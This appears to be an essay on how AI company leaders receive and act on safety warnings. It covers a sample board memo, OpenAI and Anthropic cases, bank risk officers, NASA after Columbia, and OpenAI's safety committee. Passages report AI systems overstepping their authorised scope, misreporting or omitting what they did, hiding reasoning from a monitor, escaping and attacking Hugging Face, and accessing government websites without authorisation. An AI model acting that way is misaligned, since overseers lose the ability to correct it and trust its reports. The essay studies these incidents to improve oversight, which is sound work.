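> To the board of directors, for decision today: Please approve $50 million a year for stronger safeguards on the new model. They take three weeks to install, and the general launch is in three weeks. Our tests suggest that the model would triple the chance that an attempt at this kind of attack succeeds. The yearly chance of at least one attack that does $1 billion of damage would rise from about 10% to 26%. This adds about $200 million a year in expected harm, mostly to people outside the company. The true figure could be as low as $20 million or as high as $2 billion, mainly because we don't know how often attempts succeed today. The safeguards are worth their cost if the figure is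 above $50 million. Suppose that on the Thursday before launch, an analyst finds five accounts that seem to belong to one group. They have asked about all three steps of an attack, and the model has answered a few of the questions. Identifying them will take ten days, but the launch notice goes out at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the chief executive is on a flight until three. Please agree now that the safety lead can hold the launch for ten days if any group gets help with all three steps. The launch should also wait for a board vote if a retest with the safeguards on shows that the model still raises the chance of success by more than half, or if a test leader objects in writing with an example. Each week we wait to approve the safeguards will either delay the launch, at a cost of $3 million, or leave the model without them for a week, which adds about $4 million in expected harm (range: $0.4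 million to $40 million).

The request comes first because directors may not read to the end. Dodson and colleagues cite a study in which policymakers read in detail only 27% of what they received and did not read 35% of it at all.

The estimate has a wide range because experts' totals can differ by a factor of ten, as they did in the cyberattack models. The $50 million threshold makes that range easier to use. A director who thinks the safety team overestimated the added harm threefold can still vote for the safeguards, since $67 million is above the threshold. A director who thinks the estimate is ten times too high should vote against them, and the quantity they would need to discuss is in the memo.

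The memo includes the scenario mainly because people remember stories longer than figures. The scenario is about the company's own launch because *Anecdotal Bias in Capital Allocation Depends on Anecdote Similarity* reports that anecdotes influence investment decisions more when they resemble the project in question. It ends before anyone is hurt and avoids emotional language, which should reduce the lingering bias that Musolff and colleagues found. Neutral wording may also make the scenario easier to forget, but the safety lead should accept that drawback. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* found that people discounted statistics about a treatment when they also read about someone for whom it hadn't worked. A story about a disaster could likewise lead directors to ignore the 26%, so the memo gives the figures first, although Allen and colleagues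 did not establish which order works better.

The trigger has the least experimental support. The main evidence for it is the GPT-4o episode, in which testers felt something was wrong but no rule determined how much their unease should count. Requiring a written objection with an example gives directors something they can examine. It also discourages objections based on a vague feeling, some of which will be right. The safety lead should therefore help testers find examples instead of waiting for them.

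The memo includes the cost of waiting because a board can otherwise postpone the decision and feel it has chosen the cautious option. Among the local officials, 89% rated cost-effectiveness data as important. Directors can avoid both weekly costs by approving the safeguards today. If they miss the deadline, they could reasonably disagree about which cost to accept, because the two are close.

### A trial with real directors

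A better test would randomly give directors one of four versions of the same memo, containing the numbers, the scenario, both, or only a red rating. Each director would decide whether to pay for the safeguards. Researchers would also vary the probability tenfold. If directors who read the numbers spent more on the larger risk and the others did not, that would be good evidence that numbers improve decisions. The test should include cases where launching is the right choice, because a format that makes directors delay every launch has not helped them understand the risk.

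The researchers should ask directors to explain the danger in their own words, then ask again three months later, around the time of the next board meeting. Directors also decide in groups, where one confident person can have more influence than a good memo, so part of the trial should use whole boards. A second stage could randomize the format of real board papers on less serious risks and track what each board approves over the next year. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* describes a field experiment of this kind, in which researchers emailed legislators different versions of a policy brief about child maltreatment.

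Finding enough directors would be difficult. If half of them would approve the safeguards without the scenario and 60% with it, the trial would need about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the response rate Dodson and colleagues got, the researchers would have to invite nearly 19,000. The twelve companies that METR found with published safety frameworks would have only about 120 directors in total, assuming ten each. Even if all of them took part, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more, so most participants would have to come from other industries.

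## Did leaders lack the information or the will to act?

A good memo helps only if leaders would act once they understood the danger. If a chief executive understands it and still prefers to launch, the safety lead needs something else, such as outside pressure or a rule that takes away the choice. So it matters whether leaders of AI companies that went ahead despite warnings lacked the information or the will to act.

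The evidence in some cases is sworn testimony or a company's own admission, and in others it is what unnamed employees told journalists. Leaders' motives are also harder to establish than their knowledge, because an email can prove that an executive received a warning but seldom shows why the executive set it aside.

### What OpenAI's directors knew before November 2023

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review new models before public release, but it had not reviewed this one. In 2024, Microsoft at first denied to the New York Times that the test had used GPT-4, then admitted that it had and that the board had not approved it beforehand.

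OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee raised it with one of them on the way out of a long board meeting. Sam Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting. Altman had also told the directors that the panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, gives much the same account of both episodes.

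Nathan Labenz, whom OpenAI had recruited to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release, gave a separate warning. He says he took his worries to a director who had not yet tried the model, and that OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme, though this is only his account. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

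Former directors have since repeated some of this under oath, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Toner and Tasha McCauley both explained why the board fired Altman in 2023, Fortune (2026) reported. In a deposition quoted by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them, and that OpenAI's structure only worked if its leaders kept the board informed.

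Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a similar problem one level down. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. Press accounts disagree about whether the safety board eventually reviewed the model.

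They also disagree about which model was involved. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley connected the false claim to a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. But GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after the Bing test, so reporters have probably merged two episodes. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* treats the Indian test separately, as one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman.

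Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation, but Musk owned a rival AI company and his lawyers chose much of what the jury heard. McCauley had voted to fire Altman, so she had her own decision to defend. The judge warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome doesn't settle what Altman told his directors.

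OpenAI can also point to an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the directors had fired Altman because trust had broken down, not over product safety or security. I don't think this contradicts the directors much. If they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety reviews, the loss of trust also left them without a good way to judge whether the products were safe.

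The directors probably lacked information, and Microsoft's admission makes the Indian case hard to dispute. But if the directors and Murati are right, Altman knew which reviews had taken place, and a clearer report from the safety team would not have helped, because he decided how much of it the board heard.

### Five days in November

When the directors did act, the change did not last, so it failed the fourth test. They fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and said publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

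Even some safety staff signed the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for human-level AI, told the court she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety than OpenAI did. She may have been right. But the directors had shown employees almost none of their evidence, so staff couldn't check the accusation against a chief executive they knew. A board that overrules a popular chief executive on safety grounds also has to persuade the employees, probably within days.

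Some of the evidence had been slow to reach the directors. Ilya Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley said Sutskever eventually sent dozens of pages of examples. If he kept most of them to himself until that autumn, which seems likely, then even a seat on the board was not enough to make him feel safe speaking up.

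### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Executives almost certainly understood the danger, because the announcement said that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

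The team does not seem to have received its share. Fortune (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra computing power between quarterly budget meetings. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither answered Fortune's questions. According to the summary of the New Yorker investigation, the team received 1–2% of the company's computing power, often on the oldest hardware.

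The 20% and 1–2% figures are not directly comparable. Spread evenly over four years, 20% is 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power then doubled, 1–2% of the new total would be 2–4% of the original amount, still less than 5%. OpenAI could have meant to provide more in later years, since its promise had no yearly schedule, but it ruled this out when it dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so part of the story doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

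This is the best evidence in the early record that leaders lacked the will to act. They received the request, had publicly endorsed the reason for it, and changed a decision, but did not follow through in the budget. This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Murati may have resented being misled about a safety review and still thought, in a particular week, that a product needed the chips more. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said that the mission did not necessarily need it.

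Even if the team had argued its requests better, it would have faced the same competition every quarter. It needed a quarterly amount, fixed in advance, that managers could not take back without going to the board.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Five months earlier, the first version of its Preparedness Framework had committed the company to testing new models for catastrophic dangers. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests into about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," an unnamed employee told the newspaper.

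The Wall Street Journal later reported that testers had worked 20-hour days, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In August it published a rating of "medium" for persuasion, which its framework allowed for release. More testing time might therefore have led to the same decision, and none of these reports describes a specific danger that testers found and executives ignored.

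They do describe leaders choosing how much they could find out. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each week of testing has a 40% chance of finding it. Testers with four weeks will find it 87% of the time, and testers with one week 40% of the time. If an executive allows only one week and the testers miss the fault, the executive can truthfully say that nobody reported a problem. In a case like this, the information is missing because of the executive's choice, so the safety lead would do better to argue about the length of the tests before they start than about the results afterwards.

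### The account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems for detecting misuse flagged it for violent content. The Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that about a dozen employees had discussed the account at the time, and that some had urged managers to tell the Canadian police. The managers decided against it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, but said the account had not met its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

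Eight deaths are far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and the warning concerned one user, not a model. The case is still useful because managers with the authority to act heard the warning months in advance and rejected it for a stated reason.

The reason had some merit. If one in 500 flagged accounts belongs to a future attacker, reporting all of them sends police to 499 people who would have harmed nobody, some of them teenagers in distress. Leaders who decline to report accounts after weighing this do not necessarily lack the will to act. But the staff who read this user's messages apparently thought the user was more dangerous than the typical flagged user, and outsiders can't tell whether managers considered that argument or only checked the account against the rule.

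In February, within weeks of the fatal shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting accounts and told the Canadian government that it would report the same account under the new criteria. Some employees had already argued for reporting it in June.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

The record improves in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra "out of security concerns voiced by its researchers", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than the previous version at staying within the scope users had authorised and at reporting its work back to them. It did not always describe accurately what it had done. These failures are more dangerous together, because users can't correct an overstep they don't know about.

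OpenAI has not said who decided. Saachi Jain explained the decision to the press, but outsiders don't know whether Altman accepted a recommendation from Jain's staff or had to be persuaded.

The timing made the decision costly, because OpenAI confirmed it on the eve of its annual developer conference. Jackson noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The investor reaction counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to make its models sound impressively powerful. But OpenAI kept the base model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it, so it lost a launch and some months of refinement but could reuse the most expensive part.

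OpenAI released the replacements, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a milder form of one of the two faults that led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce the problem. The company may well have been right to release these models, but its standard for honest reporting by models looks less firm in November than it did in September.

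GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout. On the day the Wall Street Journal broke the news about its successor, Britain's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Leaders find it much easier to hold back a model nobody is using yet than to withdraw one that customers depend on, so a warning is more useful before launch than a month after.

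### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. It mainly wanted to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

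Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

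Anthropic also announced, as an experiment, that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than a six-week delay that happens only once. If Anthropic continues the practice for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, the forecasters' median estimate is that full automation of AI research would come two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

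The estimate doesn't make the six-week delay pointless, since Anthropic said the time was for security and alignment. If the weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, the delay has worked, even if capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. Outsiders can't yet check this. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, and they could perhaps answer that question.

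Another difficulty with counting this as a warning that prevailed is that nobody has described a warning. Amodei was writing about AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and had publicly called for a slower pace in September. Anthropic's security and alignment staff may have had to press for the delay, or leadership may have asked them how long they needed. If leadership asked, safety teams could learn very little from the case about persuading a chief executive, though it would show how much the choice of chief executive matters.

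It is also reasonable to suspect the motives behind this caution. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to shape their own regulation as share listings and the midterm elections approached. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so it no longer needed to impress buyers of the offering. But the essay also proposes legislation, and a company asking for rules is more credible if it appears to follow them already.

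### Executives who seem out of touch

Six days before Amodei's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

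OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pretraining. In Mills's account, neither company addressed whether its executives understand what their staff are seeing.

The complaint is hard to reconcile with other evidence. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he wrote that many executives hide how frightened they are. Altman and Amodei were both telling the public that month that their most advanced models were dangerous. Executives who say this to the United Nations know about the risk in general.

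Leaders who fear a disaster could still be unaware of specific warning signs. A chief executive might put the chance of disaster at 20% and not know that a model hid its reasoning from a monitor last Tuesday. OpenAI's chief scientist had worried about advanced AI for years, yet the company underestimated the models that broke into Hugging Face. The employees and Coxon can therefore both be right, and better communication inside the companies would help even leaders who are already afraid to understand particular warnings.

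The article doesn't give the number of sources who made the complaint, and unnamed staff can be mistaken about what executives know. A safety lead could easily check by asking each executive to write down the three most worrying results from the latest tests.

### What the successes have in common

| Case | Did the warning arrive in time? | Did it change the decision? | Did the change last? | Best available evidence |
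|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Not to the directors | No | – | Microsoft's admission and directors' accounts |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes, OpenAI made a pledge | No | Public pledge, Leike's statement, anonymous reports |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Testers had about a week | No | – | Anonymous reports, which OpenAI partly disputes |
| Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 | Yes | Managers banned the account but did not tell police | OpenAI changed its rule after the shooting | OpenAI's confirmation, with anonymous reports of the debate |
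| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | OpenAI's statements |
| Anthropic's pretraining, 2026 | No warning is public | Yes | Too early to tell | Amodei's essay |

A lack of information is the main explanation only in the Indian case, where the directors were the ones who lacked it. In most of the other cases, someone with authority knew enough to act differently, or could have learned enough by allowing more time. Clearer briefings alone therefore probably won't solve the problem.

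In both decisions from late 2026, the company compared a model, or its own readiness, with a standard. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had strengthened its alignment thresholds in August, during the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in. It has not published the exact threshold that GPT-6.1 missed, but it had committed to having one before it knew the results. In the sycophancy episode of 2025, by contrast, testers were uneasy but had no threshold to compare the model with.

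A threshold set in advance can also work against a warning. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police gave managers a reason to do nothing. Companies can also lower a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Semafor reported that earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to make it safe. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nine months later the company held itself to a higher standard, but it had chosen that standard recently and could revise it. Setting a threshold in advance seems to help mainly when the people who set it have thought about the hard cases and can't change it alone.

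The second thing the successes share is that they came soon after incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, gave two reasons for the company's new safeguards: the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous. A week before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Amodei denies that an incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and there is no reason to doubt him about the immediate cause, but Anthropic had spent the late summer responding to break-ins by its own models. Axios reported that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. Delaying work for security was therefore already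 familiar by November.

The companies also gave up unusually little by being cautious that autumn. OpenAI kept its base model and released a replacement within two months, and Anthropic continued its research. Each company knew that its closest rival was slowing down too, and OpenAI representatives said they had discussed pausing with both Anthropic and Google. The Superalignment team had asked OpenAI to give up more, a large share of its scarcest resource for years, while rivals were giving up nothing comparable.

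The two successes share at least three features, so nobody can say which feature was responsible. They do show that the will to act can change within the same company and under the same chief executive. Altman ran OpenAI both when it tested GPT-4o in a week and when it scrapped GPT-6.1. By September 2026, three things had changed: how much the company had to give up to be cautious, how recently something had gone wrong, and whether the public was watching. A safety lead can influence the first by bringing leaders an option that takes six weeks instead of a year, though for some dangers only the longer option will be enough.

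### Failures leak more than successes

The public record almost certainly makes leaders look less responsive than they are. Employees who lose an argument about safety have a reason to call a journalist, but those who win have no reason to break a confidentiality agreement to report that a manager delayed a launch by a week so engineers could fix a flaw a tester had found.

Suppose a company's leaders receive 100 serious warnings, act on 80 and reject 20. Half of the rejected warnings become public, but only 5% of the accepted ones do. Newspaper readers hear about 10 rejected warnings and 4 accepted ones, and conclude that leaders reject about 71% of warnings when the true figure is 20%. Coverage of a company that did reject most warnings would look much the same, so readers can't tell from the published cases which kind of company they are reading about.

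For the largest decisions, the bias may have started to reverse, so that the public hears more about warnings leaders heeded than about those they rejected. By late 2026 restraint had become good publicity, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to announce it. A company can publicise one cancelled launch and say nothing about five smaller warnings it rejected that month. Some warnings are never heeded or rejected, because an employee decided not to give them or a tight schedule ended the tests too soon.

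Companies could settle much of this question by logging each recommendation from the safety team, including the date, who received it, what they decided and why, and whether the decision still held six months later. Evaluators with employee-like access could then publish the totals without revealing anything about the models. Until then, the cases in the table are better evidence of how warnings fail than of how often they fail.

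## Where independence from management helps and where it fails

In most of the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who weighed a warning were also responsible for releasing the model. One remedy is to have people who don't answer to those executives judge the warnings. Supporters think anyone whose boss and budget depend on a launch will find reasons to approve it. Opponents reply that people who aren't involved in the work hear about problems late and understand them poorly, while engineers come to treat safety as somebody else's job. Banks and NASA have tried several versions of this remedy, and investigators have written at length about the ones that failed.

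### Four degrees of separation

A company can separate the people who judge risk from those who build its systems to different degrees. The four usual arrangements differ mainly in who can overrule or remove the people who judge risk.

| Arrangement | Answers to | What it can do | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety team | An executive | Test models and recommend safeguards | Executives set its budget and can dissolve it |
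| Risk officer | The board | Warn directors without a manager's permission | Relies on the business for information |
| Internal audit | The board, usually its audit committee | Check whether the company follows its own rules | Often arrives after the decision |
| Board committee or trust | Its own charter, or the other directors | Stop a release, or replace directors | Part-time members who rely on briefings |

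### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks offer the best data, because large American banks publish details of their senior staff and the crisis of 2007–08 tested all of them at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets. They scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009. Four parts of the score covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance and whether it met more often than average.

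Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. To measure extreme losses, Ellul and Yerramilli averaged each bank's share returns on its worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen days a year. The average loss on those days was 4.7% over the whole period. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, the loss in the following year was 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the statistical method, which would bring the average down to between 4.1% and 4.4%. This improvement is useful but modest, and it was measured on days that were far less severe than a catastrophe.

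It is also unclear how much of the improvement the risk officers caused. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, and the result held, but they still think both explanations are partly right and very hard to separate. One of their tests favours the explanation that a bank's existing culture drives both. Banks that suffered the worst losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. If independence mainly reflects a company's existing culture, the companies that most need it will be the slowest to adopt it.

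The score measures rank and pay but not the reporting line. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the reporting line directly. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Many advocates of direct access want security chiefs to report to the chief executive, but this finding suggests they should aim for the board.

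However, the finding depends on very few banks. The researchers knew the reporting lines at only 85 of the 372 banks in the full sample. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. Share returns in the full sample had a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, so the average for seven banks picked at random would typically differ from the true average by about 13 points. The researchers adjusted for size, capital and other differences, which helps, but they acknowledged they had no good way to rule out hidden differences.

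Their other results suggest that independence does not help by itself. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board or a risk committee had no better share returns than other banks. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some tests they did worse. Aebi and his co-authors suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholder wealth, which before the crisis meant taking more risk. Directors who are independent of the chief executive can still depend on the shareholders, who may want the launch even more than the chief executive does.

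Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) likewise found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, because many large and complex banks chose to have one before American law required it. A bank makes money by taking risks, and its committee may be there to keep risk at the level the board wants. If an AI company's board wants to win a race, an excellent risk committee could help it take the amount of risk that winning requires. Ellul (2015) similarly qualified the more hopeful findings in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, writing that a strong risk function can restrain extreme losses when it fits the bank's business model and culture.

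### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. In evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009, he wrote that he had told the board the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in late 2004. HBOS appointed a sales executive as group risk director, and according to Moore, that person had never worked as a risk manager.

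Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal as a whistleblower, and HBOS settled it on terms that kept him quiet for years. The accounting firm KPMG investigated his allegations for the bank and rejected them, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor and had an interest in keeping it as a client. In 2008 Lloyds TSB and British taxpayers had to rescue HBOS. By then Crosby was deputy chairman of the financial regulator. He denied Moore's allegations but resigned the day after Moore's evidence became public.

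I doubt HBOS would have survived even if it had listened to Moore. His job was to make sure the bank followed financial regulations, and much of his concern was about how staff sold products to ordinary customers. But the bank's largest losses, about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, came from lending to companies, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards.

But the commission's 2013 report supported his broader complaint. It found that HBOS had designed its central risk function to be weak. The business divisions held the real power, and successive risk directors had little experience of managing risk and knew their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank. A risk director who hopes to run a lending division has a reason not to annoy the people who run it now, and reporting to the board wouldn't change that.

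Regulators have since made risk officers harder to remove. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advised that a bank should get its board's approval before dismissing its chief risk officer, generally announce the dismissal, and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. EU law also requires the dismissal to be approved by the directors who oversee management. HBOS's board might have sided with Crosby anyway, but the Basel advice would have had the bank explain the dismissal to its regulator in 2004, four years before the bank failed.

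### NASA after Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers turned down or cancelled each request. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA had safety staff in the relevant meetings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report that August, described them as passive. They went along with the analysis instead of questioning it, and engineers with doubts didn't use them as a channel. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster, so managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA's usual rule required proof that a shuttle was safe, but the engineers found they had to prove that this one was unsafe,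 which they could not do without the photographs.

The investigators traced much of this passivity to funding. The shuttle programme paid for the work of safety offices at NASA's centres, so those offices depended on the managers they were supposed to check. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters to give safety an independent voice. That office set policy but had no direct authority over safety staff in the shuttle programme, and seventeen years after Challenger, those staff still said little in meetings.

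The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, and verify for itself that a launch was ready. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the board's models was the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where a central technical organisation has to approve departures from its requirements.

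If an AI company copied this, the people who wrote the testing standard would also decide whether a team could skip a test or count a strange result as harmless. This would give them more power than commenting on a finished report does. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff decided whether the agents that later attacked Hugging Face could keep running. Under this arrangement, someone with no stake in the test's timetable would have decided.

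NASA's leaders could still overrule their safety staff. In June 2006 the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, put on record that they opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam on part of its tank might break off. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Senior people had recorded their objections before the launch, and Griffin took personal responsibility for overruling them. In 2003 the doubts never reached a formal decision, so nobody senior had to overrule them.

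### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the same month the company dissolved its Superalignment team. The committee's first members were Sam Altman, three other directors and five senior technical staff (OpenAI, 2024). It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman's membership meant he was helping to advise the board on how to supervise the company he ran.

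That arrangement ended after less than four months, when Altman left the committee in September 2024. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted his departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its safety concerns. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, in addition to its briefings from executives.

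The committee's present powers come from a negotiation with two state governments. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose, and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The committee stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

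The last condition addresses a problem that Aebi and colleagues suspected in banks: independent directors may have pushed for risk on the shareholders' behalf. The power to halt a model that passes its tests also matters, because thresholds can miss a danger, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported Kolter's comment that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about safety and security across widely used AI systems, including harm to people's mental health.

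The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that neither the dates nor the reasons are public. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that neither requested delay mattered much to the company.

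In its report, the campaign is more worried about the committee's resources. All the members are part-time directors, and in September there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards. If its members learned of the escapes only then, they had the power to stop the tests before the attack but would not have known there was a reason to.

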